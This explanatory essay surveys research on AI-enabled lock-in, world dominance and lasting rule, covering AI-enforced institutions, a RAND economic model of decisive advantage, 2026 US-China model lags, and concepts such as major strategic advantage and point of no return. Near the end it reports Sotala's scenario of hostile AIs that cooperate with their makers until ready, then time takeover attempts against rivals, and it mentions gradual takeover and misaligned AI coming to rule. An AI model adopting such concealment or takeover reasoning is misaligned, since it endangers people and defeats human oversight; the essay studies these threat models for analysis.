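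The last source is **internal rebellion**. A regime's own soldiers or police may launch a coup or refuse to stop one, as in Arden's year 12, but if loyal AI did those jobs, nobody in a position to betray the regime would want to. Rebels may also defeat a regime whose supporters keep fighting for it, but this becomes implausible if the difference in power is large enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI lie detection and video surveillance could help a government find dissenters before they organise. Technology might therefore prevent both kinds of rebellion, but preventing a coup depends on the AI's loyalty and preventing an uprising mostly on the ruler's strength.

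Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that this list is exhaustive, and any hazard it omits would add to the total. Suppose an institution eliminated all four, but a fifth that nobody had thought of caused a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The institution would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. To be able to rule indefinitely, it would have to keep finding and reducing the remaining hazards.

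### Becoming stable gradually

An institution that aims to last a million years could build up its stability in stages. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant actor might initially invest enough to expect a few decades of stability, use those decades to extend its expected lifespan to a few hundred years, and so on. This would spread out the effort, give people time to develop more reliable AI, and let the rulers put off deciding exactly which values to preserve. Lock-in might then happen gradually, with no specific date.

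Rulers might start this process without any ambition to control the distant future. If AI sped up technological progress and the social processes that lead to war, a human could live through many upheavals in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to keep their positions and stay alive might have to make society much more stable. Once they had set up systems such as inspections and AI that enforced agreements, making society even more stable might take little extra effort.

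The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, then use those 20 years to do the same for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

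Suppose that a world government has a 95 percent chance of surviving each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each one after it is twice as long as the one before. The government would have about a 42 percent chance (0.95¹⁷) of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. But its chance of lasting forever would be zero, because every further period would bring another 5 percent risk. For the government to have a chance of lasting forever, the risk per period would also have to shrink. If the risk halved each time, from 5 percent to 2.5 to 1.25 and so on, that chance would be about 90 percent.

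Historical averages don't settle how long world dominance would last, because a government's risk of falling can change. A government that lasts 15 years on average would be very unlikely to survive 1,000 years if its yearly risk stayed the same, but one that steadily reduced that risk could last much longer. The averages are more informative about the early years, before a new ruler has had time to reduce the risk. MacAskill's example starts with a government that is already very likely to survive its first decade, and many governments that took power by force had worse prospects.

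Uncertainty about the hazard makes a similar difference. Finnveden and colleagues call an institution very stable if an extremely well-informed observer who had seen millions of similar civilisations would give it a very high probability of lasting. We might therefore be only 50 percent sure that an institution is very stable without thinking it has a 50 percent chance of collapsing in any particular century.

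For example, suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a new world government has a hazard close to zero and an 80 percent chance that its hazard is 1 percent a year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 20 percent. If we instead used the average hazard of 0.8 percent for every year, we would get only 0.03 percent. If the government lasted 500 years, we should be about 97 percent sure that it was the stable kind.

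Finnveden and colleagues write that if society has some fixed probability each year of entering a very stable state, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. Suppose that each new world order has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent and that another replaces it if it fails. The chance that one of the first ten becomes permanent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, but the chance for the first is only 10 percent. This is a reason to expect that some order will eventually last, but not that it will be the first to dominate the world.

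Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution solid, but are less certain about aligning AI and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation.

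Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and might bring contact with alien civilisations, which could be stronger. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that somebody could build a society this stable, and that the probability should be put at 20 percent or higher. They mostly don't address the probability that somebody will build one, which is lower.

### Lasting without a single ruler

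MacAskill is more willing to discuss likelihood, and he focuses mostly on whether values persist rather than particular regimes. He uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. He thinks the American founders may already have had such an effect. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, some of the founders' values could last extremely long, even though the government they created has changed considerably.

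He describes several ways in which a ruler's values could outlast today's limits. In the 1950s, Stalin could have stayed in power indefinitely if he had been able to upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also choose the values of the next generation. A dictatorship whose citizens were designed to support it wouldn't need to watch them. People might even alter their own minds permanently. For example, a zealot might remove his own ability to doubt.

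MacAskill points out that a dictatorship doesn't guarantee any of this, because the dictator might later give up power or reconsider. But he thinks a dictator is likely to want to entrench their rule and would hear fewer opposing arguments than other people do. Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He is not confident that the particular events he describes will happen.

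An order could also last without anyone dominating the world. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, and stayed that way, a balance of power could last as long as a world government. International relations scholars call this defence-dominance. In the past it has always been temporary, because new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. MacAskill suggests that space could be different. If star systems are very easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, so the method of allocating them, such as "finders keepers" or an auction, could fix the distribution of power for the rest of history.

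Defence-dominance would protect rivals against an actor who tried to conquer them, so that actor might never get a DSA. If someone did gain control of everything first, no outsider could take it away. But a distant colony that rebelled would also be easy to defend, so the ruler would have to make sure that all settlers were loyal before they left. MacAskill's example is closer to several powers locking in their shares than to one power ruling everyone.

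Rivals could also use AI to make agreements that last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes treaties under which two countries verifiably limit what their automated armies can do, and "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement from outside. Such a treaty could continue even if both countries came to regret it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it. A world order could then become almost permanent without anyone seizing power.

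### Drift, rot and competition

The most important objection to *AGI and Lock-in* is that AI systems could all lose their loyalty together. If many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on each decision, the majority can overrule the few whose values have changed. But Finnveden and colleagues say that this works for drift that is "effectively random", and copies of the same AI may all react in the same way to a new technology or persuasive argument. If there is a 1 percent chance per century that all of them change together, adding more copies doesn't reduce it, and the original goals have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. A mistake in the original AI would be worse, because error correction would preserve it.

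The best protection against shared drift is to consult copies that haven't had the experience that caused it. If an original copy strongly disagrees with its more experienced successors, the institution has a warning. But the original copy must learn enough about the new situation to judge it, and what it learns may be what changed the others. It can also be hard to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts.

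Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could test many copies, inspect their internal computations, and avoid any subject that caused persistent disagreement. This would probably work for an institution willing to stop learning. But an institution that stopped developing technology too early could not leave the Earth before it became uninhabitable, and one that relied on inferior but stable AI would have to prevent anyone from building something better. The most stable goals may therefore be ones that a society can pursue without discovering much.

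*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic about loyalty and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It argues that AI systems will develop in ways governments can't align or punish, while automation leaves many citizens redundant and disaffected. Police can threaten a human official but not a program. This is a good objection to automating the army before solving the alignment problem. It doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, and disaffected citizens would be less dangerous to a ruler whose machines did obey. If alignment does fail, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so the human ruler's power would not be permanent, but the AI's might be.

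Hanson, who asked whether a world government would rot, raised related doubts about MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality is not enough to produce a takeover or stable values. Bacteria were considered immortal until recently, yet they compete. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't age as people do, but it "consistently rots".

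These examples are good evidence against the claim that anything that doesn't die stays the same. They are weaker evidence against *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies on resets, testing and supervision as well as immortality. A computer system can be restored from a saved copy, which is impossible for a city's founding population. Hanson's point about software is harder to answer, because restoring the original version would remove the accumulated tangles but also the changes that adapted it to new conditions. So the institution would have to limit how much its environment changed or find a way to adapt without becoming more tangled, and nobody has shown that such adaptation is possible over millions of years.

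Hanson also doubts that anyone could take over the world, because he is sceptical of a sudden intelligence explosion. That doubt doesn't affect the claim that a dominant institution could last if one arose. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its dominance wouldn't last forever. He is right, but a billion-year dictatorship would be permanent for all practical purposes.

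Hanson's last objection was to MacAskill's remedy, which was to build institutions strong enough to restrain competition while humanity reflected on its values. Hanson replied that such central powers could themselves cause the lock-in MacAskill feared.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises writing about the long-run future, including *AGI and Lock-in*, for paying too little attention to institutional dynamics, meaning how institutions steer societies towards or away from disaster. This gap is serious if the dominant institution is made up of people, because officials compete for promotion, interpret rules to suit themselves and form factions. *AGI and Lock-in* largely avoids the problem by replacing officials with AI systems that share one goal. A government that automated only its army would still have politics among its human leaders.

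A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values, since they might fight until some eliminated others, and natural selection would then continue. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) had already identified such conflict as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. Better technology could stop ageing, predict natural disasters and help governments control their populations, but it would also help governments attack each other.

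Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, gives three ways this competition might still end. Space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit not to invade each other. Or whoever first automated scientific research might pull so far ahead that no competitors remained. He estimates that a lead of a few months could then equal several centuries of scientific progress.

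## When a lead closes and when it grows

Karnofsky's scenario, in which a leader has no competitors left, depends on the lead growing, but technological leads have often shrunk. Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors as other countries copied them and caught up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model to ask when a lead in AGI would close and when it would grow.

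In the model, a first-mover advantage is an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. A decisive economic advantage (DEA) exists when economic feedback makes a lead grow by itself until the follower cannot restore balance. A first-mover advantage can fade even if it is large, or become a DEA even if it is small.

### Two blocs and four gaps

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or an alliance. Both produce a single good using capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a person can. Four gaps separate them:

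- **Technology quality** is how much each unit of labour, human or AI, produces.
- **Deployment** is how much AI labour the economy actually uses.
- **Hardware** covers the chips, data centres and energy that AI runs on.
- **Capital** covers everything else that people invest in, such as factories and machines.

The gap in income per person is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling a gap therefore squares the ratio, so a threefold lead becomes ninefold.

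Several feedback loops widen the gaps between a leader and its rivals. As AI improves, it becomes worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve it further. Higher income also pays for more hardware, which lets the leader run more AI. The gaps narrow when rivals copy the technology, adopt it later or build their own data centres.

In the model, the first-mover advantage boosts the leader's technology, deployment and hardware for between three months and two years, then fades. After that, what happens to the lead depends only on the feedbacks.

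### Two conditions for a lead to close

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds immediately to productivity. Only the technology gap T and the deployment gap D then determine whether the lead grows. Once the initial push is over, they change each year by

change in T = aT + bD

change in D = cT + dD.

The self-feedbacks a and d measure how each gap affects its own growth, and they are negative if the gap tends to close. The cross-feedbacks b and c measure how deployment improves technology and how technology increases deployment. Both gaps shrink to zero, from any starting point, if two conditions hold:

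a + d < 0, and a × d > b × c.

In Sytsma's simulations d is always negative. If a is positive, so that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, then a × d is negative and the second condition fails whatever the cross-feedbacks are. This case is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. The second condition can also fail when both self-feedbacks are negative, if each gap widens the other faster than the gaps close on their own, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

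Suppose both self-feedbacks are −0.14. Without cross-feedback, each gap would halve about every five years. If the cross-feedbacks are 0.1 each, the lead still closes, because the self-feedbacks have a negative sum (−0.28) and their product (0.0196) is greater than the product of the cross-feedbacks (0.01). But the slowest part of the gap changes at −0.14 + 0.1 = −0.04 a year, so it takes about 17 years to halve. If the cross-feedbacks are 0.2 each, their product is 0.04, which is greater than 0.0196, so the second condition fails. The gap then grows at −0.14 + 0.2 = 0.06 a year and doubles about every 12 years.

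The table shows how much richer the leader would be if it began with a 1.5-fold lead in both technology and deployment.

| Cross-feedbacks | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.22 times | 1.05 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.1 each | 2.25 times | 1.72 times | 1.44 times | 1.18 times |
| 0.2 each | 2.25 times | 4.4 times | 14.8 times | About 7,600 times |

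The three leads are identical in year 0, so their size alone can't be used to predict what will happen next. If the cross-feedbacks were 0.13 each, the leader would be 1.9 times richer after 20 years and the lead would eventually vanish. If they were 0.15, the leader would be 2.7 times richer and the lead would keep growing. Economists with imperfect data could easily confuse the two cases for decades.

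### Scarce hardware and slow investment

A shortage of hardware might seem to help the follower, because it limits how much AI the leader can run. It does slow the leader at first, but a richer bloc can also buy more hardware. Let h be the self-feedback of the hardware gap and m the strength with which extra income turns into extra hardware. When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the lead grows if

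b × m > a × (h + m).

If a and h are both −0.14 and m is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0126. With b at 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead closes. With b at 0.3, it is 0.015 and the lead grows, but only at 1 percent a year, so it takes about 69 years to double. Sytsma calls this mechanism a hardware moat. A lead can therefore be self-reinforcing in the model's sense and still grow very slowly.

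Slow investment matters less. If capital takes years to flow to the more productive bloc, the income gap opens later and the follower has more time to respond. But when hardware is plentiful, slow investment can't make a growing lead shrink.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these feedbacks, so Sytsma drew 4,000 combinations at random from wide ranges and followed each for 20 years. The runs covered four lengths of head start, each with fast and slow investment. The report classes a run as extreme if the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within the 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual spending would equal ten years of the follower's output.

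| Head start | Investment | Lead closes | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| All 4,000 runs | Both | 21% | 28% | 51% |

A longer head start hardly affected whether the lead closed, since the head start isn't part of either stability condition. It mainly affected how large a growing lead was by year 20. The runs in the fourth column also count as decisive economic advantages, but the leader was on average only 1.3 times richer after 20 years, which few people would call domination.

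Of the 2,024 runs that reached the threshold, 1,942 (96 percent) involved an intelligence explosion. In 80 others, the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two relied on the development flywheel alone, because a leader that rapidly expands its use of AI soon runs short of hardware.

This split depends heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the self-feedback of technology uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the 4,000 runs, or roughly 2,500. A positive value guarantees that the lead grows, and about 78 percent of these runs reached the 100-fold threshold. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5 percent) did. Someone who gave positive self-feedback a 20 percent chance but accepted everything else would expect about 20 percent of leads to reach the threshold instead of 51 percent.

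The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesses. It starts from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma uses a factor of four, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying by rivals. Nobody has measured that last fraction, and the argument about catching up is mostly about its size. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible dynamics, not a forecast, which is the right way to read the 51 percent.

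When there was an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. In a blog summary with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years for cases without an explosion and mentions that some cases with one took only three years.

### Early and late intervention

In a second set of simulations, the follower could respond once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", it persuades other countries to keep the leader's AI out of their markets, for example through technical standards or rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

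| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Against an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked in about 25 percent of cases if the follower began while the gap was small, and this rate fell quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. That fits the explosion cases and the weaker policies, but without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, so strength could make up for some delay. These results come from only about 80 runs.

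Strong denial fails against intelligence explosions partly because of how the model represents policy. It lowers technology's self-feedback by only 0.06, so a value that starts above 0.06 stays positive and the lead keeps growing. A policy that stopped the leader from using AI to do AI research could lower self-feedback much further, but the simulations don't include one.

It is also unclear how a follower could deny resources to a rival five times richer. At present the United States, which leads, restricts chip sales to China, making it harder for China to catch up.

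### What the model leaves out

The model's feedbacks stay constant for all 20 years, so a growing lead never levels off, and in one row of the first table it reaches 7,600-fold. In reality, a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. Feedbacks could also weaken. For example, if the cross-feedbacks in the worked example fell from 0.2 to 0.1 after year 20, the leader's 14.8-fold advantage would shrink to about 3.8-fold over the next 17 years.

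So a DEA lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Sytsma's wording on permanence varies, and the model supports only the cautious versions. Sytsma describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in the opening pages, but the definition covers only "relevant strategic timescales" without large outside shocks. The conclusion states that the outcome is not "absorbing or permanent". The blog summary still describes the 82 runs without an intelligence explosion as cases of "permanent economic dominance", although no run lasted more than 20 years.

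The assumption that AI can replace a human worker in any task also makes a lead more likely to grow. If some work still needs people, each additional AI adds less to output. In an appendix, Sytsma shows that this weakens every feedback that runs through deployment, by about half when AI and human workers contribute equally. If the product of the cross-feedbacks in the worked example were halved, from 0.04 to 0.02, the lead would still grow, but it would take nearly 500 years to double instead of 12.

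The model also leaves out war, sabotage and alliances, and it assumes that everyone's AI stays under control. A government that expected to become 100 times poorer than its rival might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. A nuclear deterrent might still protect a poor country, unless, as Pimpale's argument implies, a much richer rival could afford to disarm it. Leaving out war could therefore make the model overstate or understate the leader's advantage, depending on how early the fighting started.

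The model describes economic capacity and not political control, which is its most important limit for the question of lasting rule. Sytsma states that a DEA doesn't imply that the leader can compel anyone by force, and that turning it into political or military dominance would depend on institutions, deterrence and choice. A "bloc" in the model is an economy, which might contain competing companies, several governments and an opposition that could win the next election. The leader's economy could stay ahead for a century while different people took turns governing it.

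### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth. The leading country would grow until everyone else was economically insignificant, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. Davidson calls the piece speculative and sets military responses aside.

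When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes never changes. Davidson argues that AGI could make growth rates themselves rise, because a country could turn output into more AI and robots, which would produce more output. In his illustration, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so if a country with 60 percent of world output starts out growing at 3.3 percent a year, the rest of the world starts out growing at 2.2 percent.

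| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the divergence happens in the last few years. The formula gives infinite output in year 30, so it must fail before then, but Davidson thinks economies near the limits of technology might double in weeks. On this account, a country could trail by a modest margin for decades and then, within a few years, lose any chance of catching up.

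Trade is a problem for the argument. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a country could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Together with its allies, the United States already has more than half.

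No country makes everything it needs, and replacing foreign chip-making machinery alone would be very expensive. But a leader that expected its economy to double at least once a year might accept a temporary loss from ending trade, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can train models on a leader's published outputs, hire away its staff or take its robots apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. A superintelligent American system might direct German workers to build robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales. He thinks a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized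 power in a coup, might do so.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that copying would become much harder after an intelligence explosion. No human would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or recruit, and the leader's AI could defend them against hackers. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument is strong for espionage but weaker for other ways of copying, since a country that sells robots can't stop its customers from taking them apart.

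The winning group would also have the same problem as Bostrom's conspirators, because part of it could later outgrow the rest. Davidson replies that a common ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second reply assumes that the government remains united.

Even if one country outgrew the rest, Davidson thinks it might not stay ahead. A leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and the others would catch up. To stay ahead permanently, it would have to use its temporary lead to take something the others couldn't later copy. He gives the example of resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources could keep that share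 after losing its technological lead, though it would still have to defend the claim.

After the Industrial Revolution, other industrial countries caught up with Britain, but Mali fell further behind. Its income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about 1/25 of Britain's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). So a technology can eventually spread to everyone and still leave some countries further behind for two centuries. A leader might expect to outgrow most countries for a long time without outgrowing its strongest rival.

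### How far behind the followers are

In 2026, China is the strongest rival to the United States in AI. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

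Other researchers compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average, or six on a stricter test, according to Epoch AI. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking and other security skills. Most recently, on 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind.

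These figures differ partly because developers can tune their models to public tests. The tests DeepSeek chose implied that V4 Pro lagged by about two months, while CAISI, which included tests that DeepSeek couldn't have seen, estimated about eight. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

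Percentage gaps in test scores can be even more misleading. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 10–15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But scores bunch together when a test is too easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored about 96 percent on one mathematics competition, while on an unpublished programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, so it would solve more than 90 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

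A lag measured in months can also be misleading, because if the frontier speeds up, a follower can stay six months behind while the gap in ability widens. In his original argument, Kokotajlo missed this distinction between a lead in time and a lead in ideas.

The trend is also unclear. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the open-weight lag on one widely used index fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI instead found a small increase, from an average of 3 months between 2023 and October 2025 to 4 months in early 2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025. None of these series shows the lead growing sharply or disappearing.

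In the RAND model, a gap like this can hold steady even if the lead isn't self-reinforcing. If the leader received a push of 0.1 every year, perhaps from buying more chips, and the gap had a self-feedback of −0.14, the gap would settle at 0.1 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.71. That is roughly a twofold lead, which would last as long as the pushes continued and then fade. The measurements so far fit this pattern, but they would also fit the early years of a slowly growing lead.

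The lag also depends on what the leader does. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own computers, staff and data from what they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). If American companies could prevent such use, the lag might grow even if their own models didn't improve. If they slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy, so China might catch up more slowly than the current lag suggests.

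The gap in hardware is much larger than the gap in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, and that new capacity is doubling every nine months. At that pace, China would need more than two years to close a sevenfold gap even if the United States stopped building. In the RAND model, a hardware gap matters most if it lets the leader use AI more widely and improve its technology through that experience. The short lag in model quality suggests that copying and greater efficiency have so far offset much of the hardware advantage.

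The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. The index covers only released models, and companies sometimes hold back their best ones, so it could miss a secret lead.

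Davidson estimates that a company with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories would have $512 trillion of them after nine months if they doubled every month. That is more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. If they doubled once a year, his estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later came to think that faster doubling was more plausible, because a company might first go through an intelligence explosion in software. But the company would also have to keep its monopoly for those nine months, and at the end of 2026 no company's public lead lasts nearly that long.

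## Definitions that separate catastrophe, irreversibility and entrenchment from domination

A company with a three-month lead is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world before its rivals catch up, but it might still cause a catastrophe, seize control of its own country, or leave everyone else unable to prevent a later takeover. The terms "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage" don't describe any of these outcomes well. Writers on AI risk have developed four frameworks that do, and each drops a different part of the scenario in which someone gains an advantage, takes over the world and rules it permanently.

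### Catastrophe without domination

An AI could do enormous damage without being able to rule the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, therefore proposed a lower threshold than a DSA, called a major strategic advantage (MSA). It consists of technological and other advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious worldwide harm to human well-being, with at least ten million deaths. The definition follows Bostrom's wording for a DSA but replaces world domination with catastrophe.

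Sotala points out that to take over the world, an AI would need only certain crucial capabilities, which might include manipulating people, attacking computer networks and making biological weapons. An AI with these abilities could be dangerous even if it was worse than people at most other things, whereas the usual argument for worrying about AI is that it could become superintelligent and then take over. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. A person in charge of a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without any superhuman ability. Sotala's post summarises a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which covers capabilities that could emerge at any point between today's AI and superintelligence.

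Sotala argues that a hostile AI might attack before it has a decisive strategic advantage if several AIs are preparing at once, because every month of waiting gives a rival the chance to move first. People often assume that such an AI would cooperate with its makers until it had that advantage, since a premature attack might fail. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by ten percentage points for every month it prepares, and a rival has a 20 percent chance of moving first in any month. If the AI waits ten months, its attack is certain to succeed, but the chance that no rival has moved by then is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If it attacks after four months, its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.8⁴, or about 16 percent, so its best plan is an attack that will probably fail. If the rival's monthly chance were 2 percent instead, the AI would do best to wait the full ten months.

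Several AIs that reasoned in this way could launch a series of attacks that people contained only after great loss of life. Sotala calls this scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs". Some of the attackers might not want to rule the world, but only to reach a position where they could act freely and defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs.

The concept of a DSA is of little use for describing such attacks, because nobody comes close to world domination. It also doesn't cover an AI that destroys both humanity and itself, since nothing would be left to rule. In both cases the attacker had an MSA. Sotala adds that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make coordination and long-term planning harder, which might help another AI do even more damage later. A failed takeover could therefore make the next one more likely to succeed.

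The main weakness of the MSA concept is that it measures harm, not who holds power afterwards or for how long. Since a nuclear arsenal is enough to cause a catastrophe, several governments have had an MSA for decades, but this doesn't help predict which of them might take over the world. The definition could also exclude a bloodless takeover, since a government that persuaded every other country to disarm might rule the world without ever putting ten million lives at risk.

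One of Sotala's own examples of MSA, "the gradual takeover", shows the difficulty. In it, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until everyone depends on them. This is alarming because people can no longer take the decisions back, which a death toll doesn't measure.

### When it becomes too late to act

If an outcome is hard to reverse, the time to prevent it may run out long before it happens. This was the main point of Kokotajlo's 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. People planning their careers kept asking him when AI would take over, since a plan that takes ten years to produce results is useless if the takeover comes in five. He replied that they should ask about the point of no return, which he defined as the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk".

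He gave three examples in which that day comes before anyone, human or AI, has taken control:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon release their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.
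- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

In the first example, years might pass between the point of no return and the conquest of the world. During those years there would be no singleton, and possibly no actor with a DSA, so an observer watching for either would conclude there was still time. Kokotajlo's concept does not assume that the outcome stays open until somebody takes control. He quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses climate change as an example of a harm that can become unavoidable long before it arrives.

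Kokotajlo added that people might lose control gradually over several years rather than on a single day, or might already be losing it. One critic of the post thought that gradual loss was the normal case, and that there would probably be no identifiable point of no return. If a group's influence over AI falls by 20 percent a year, the group will have lost half of it after about three years and nine-tenths after about ten. Either date could count as the day on which the group lost the ability to reduce the risk "significantly", though nothing special happens on either of them.

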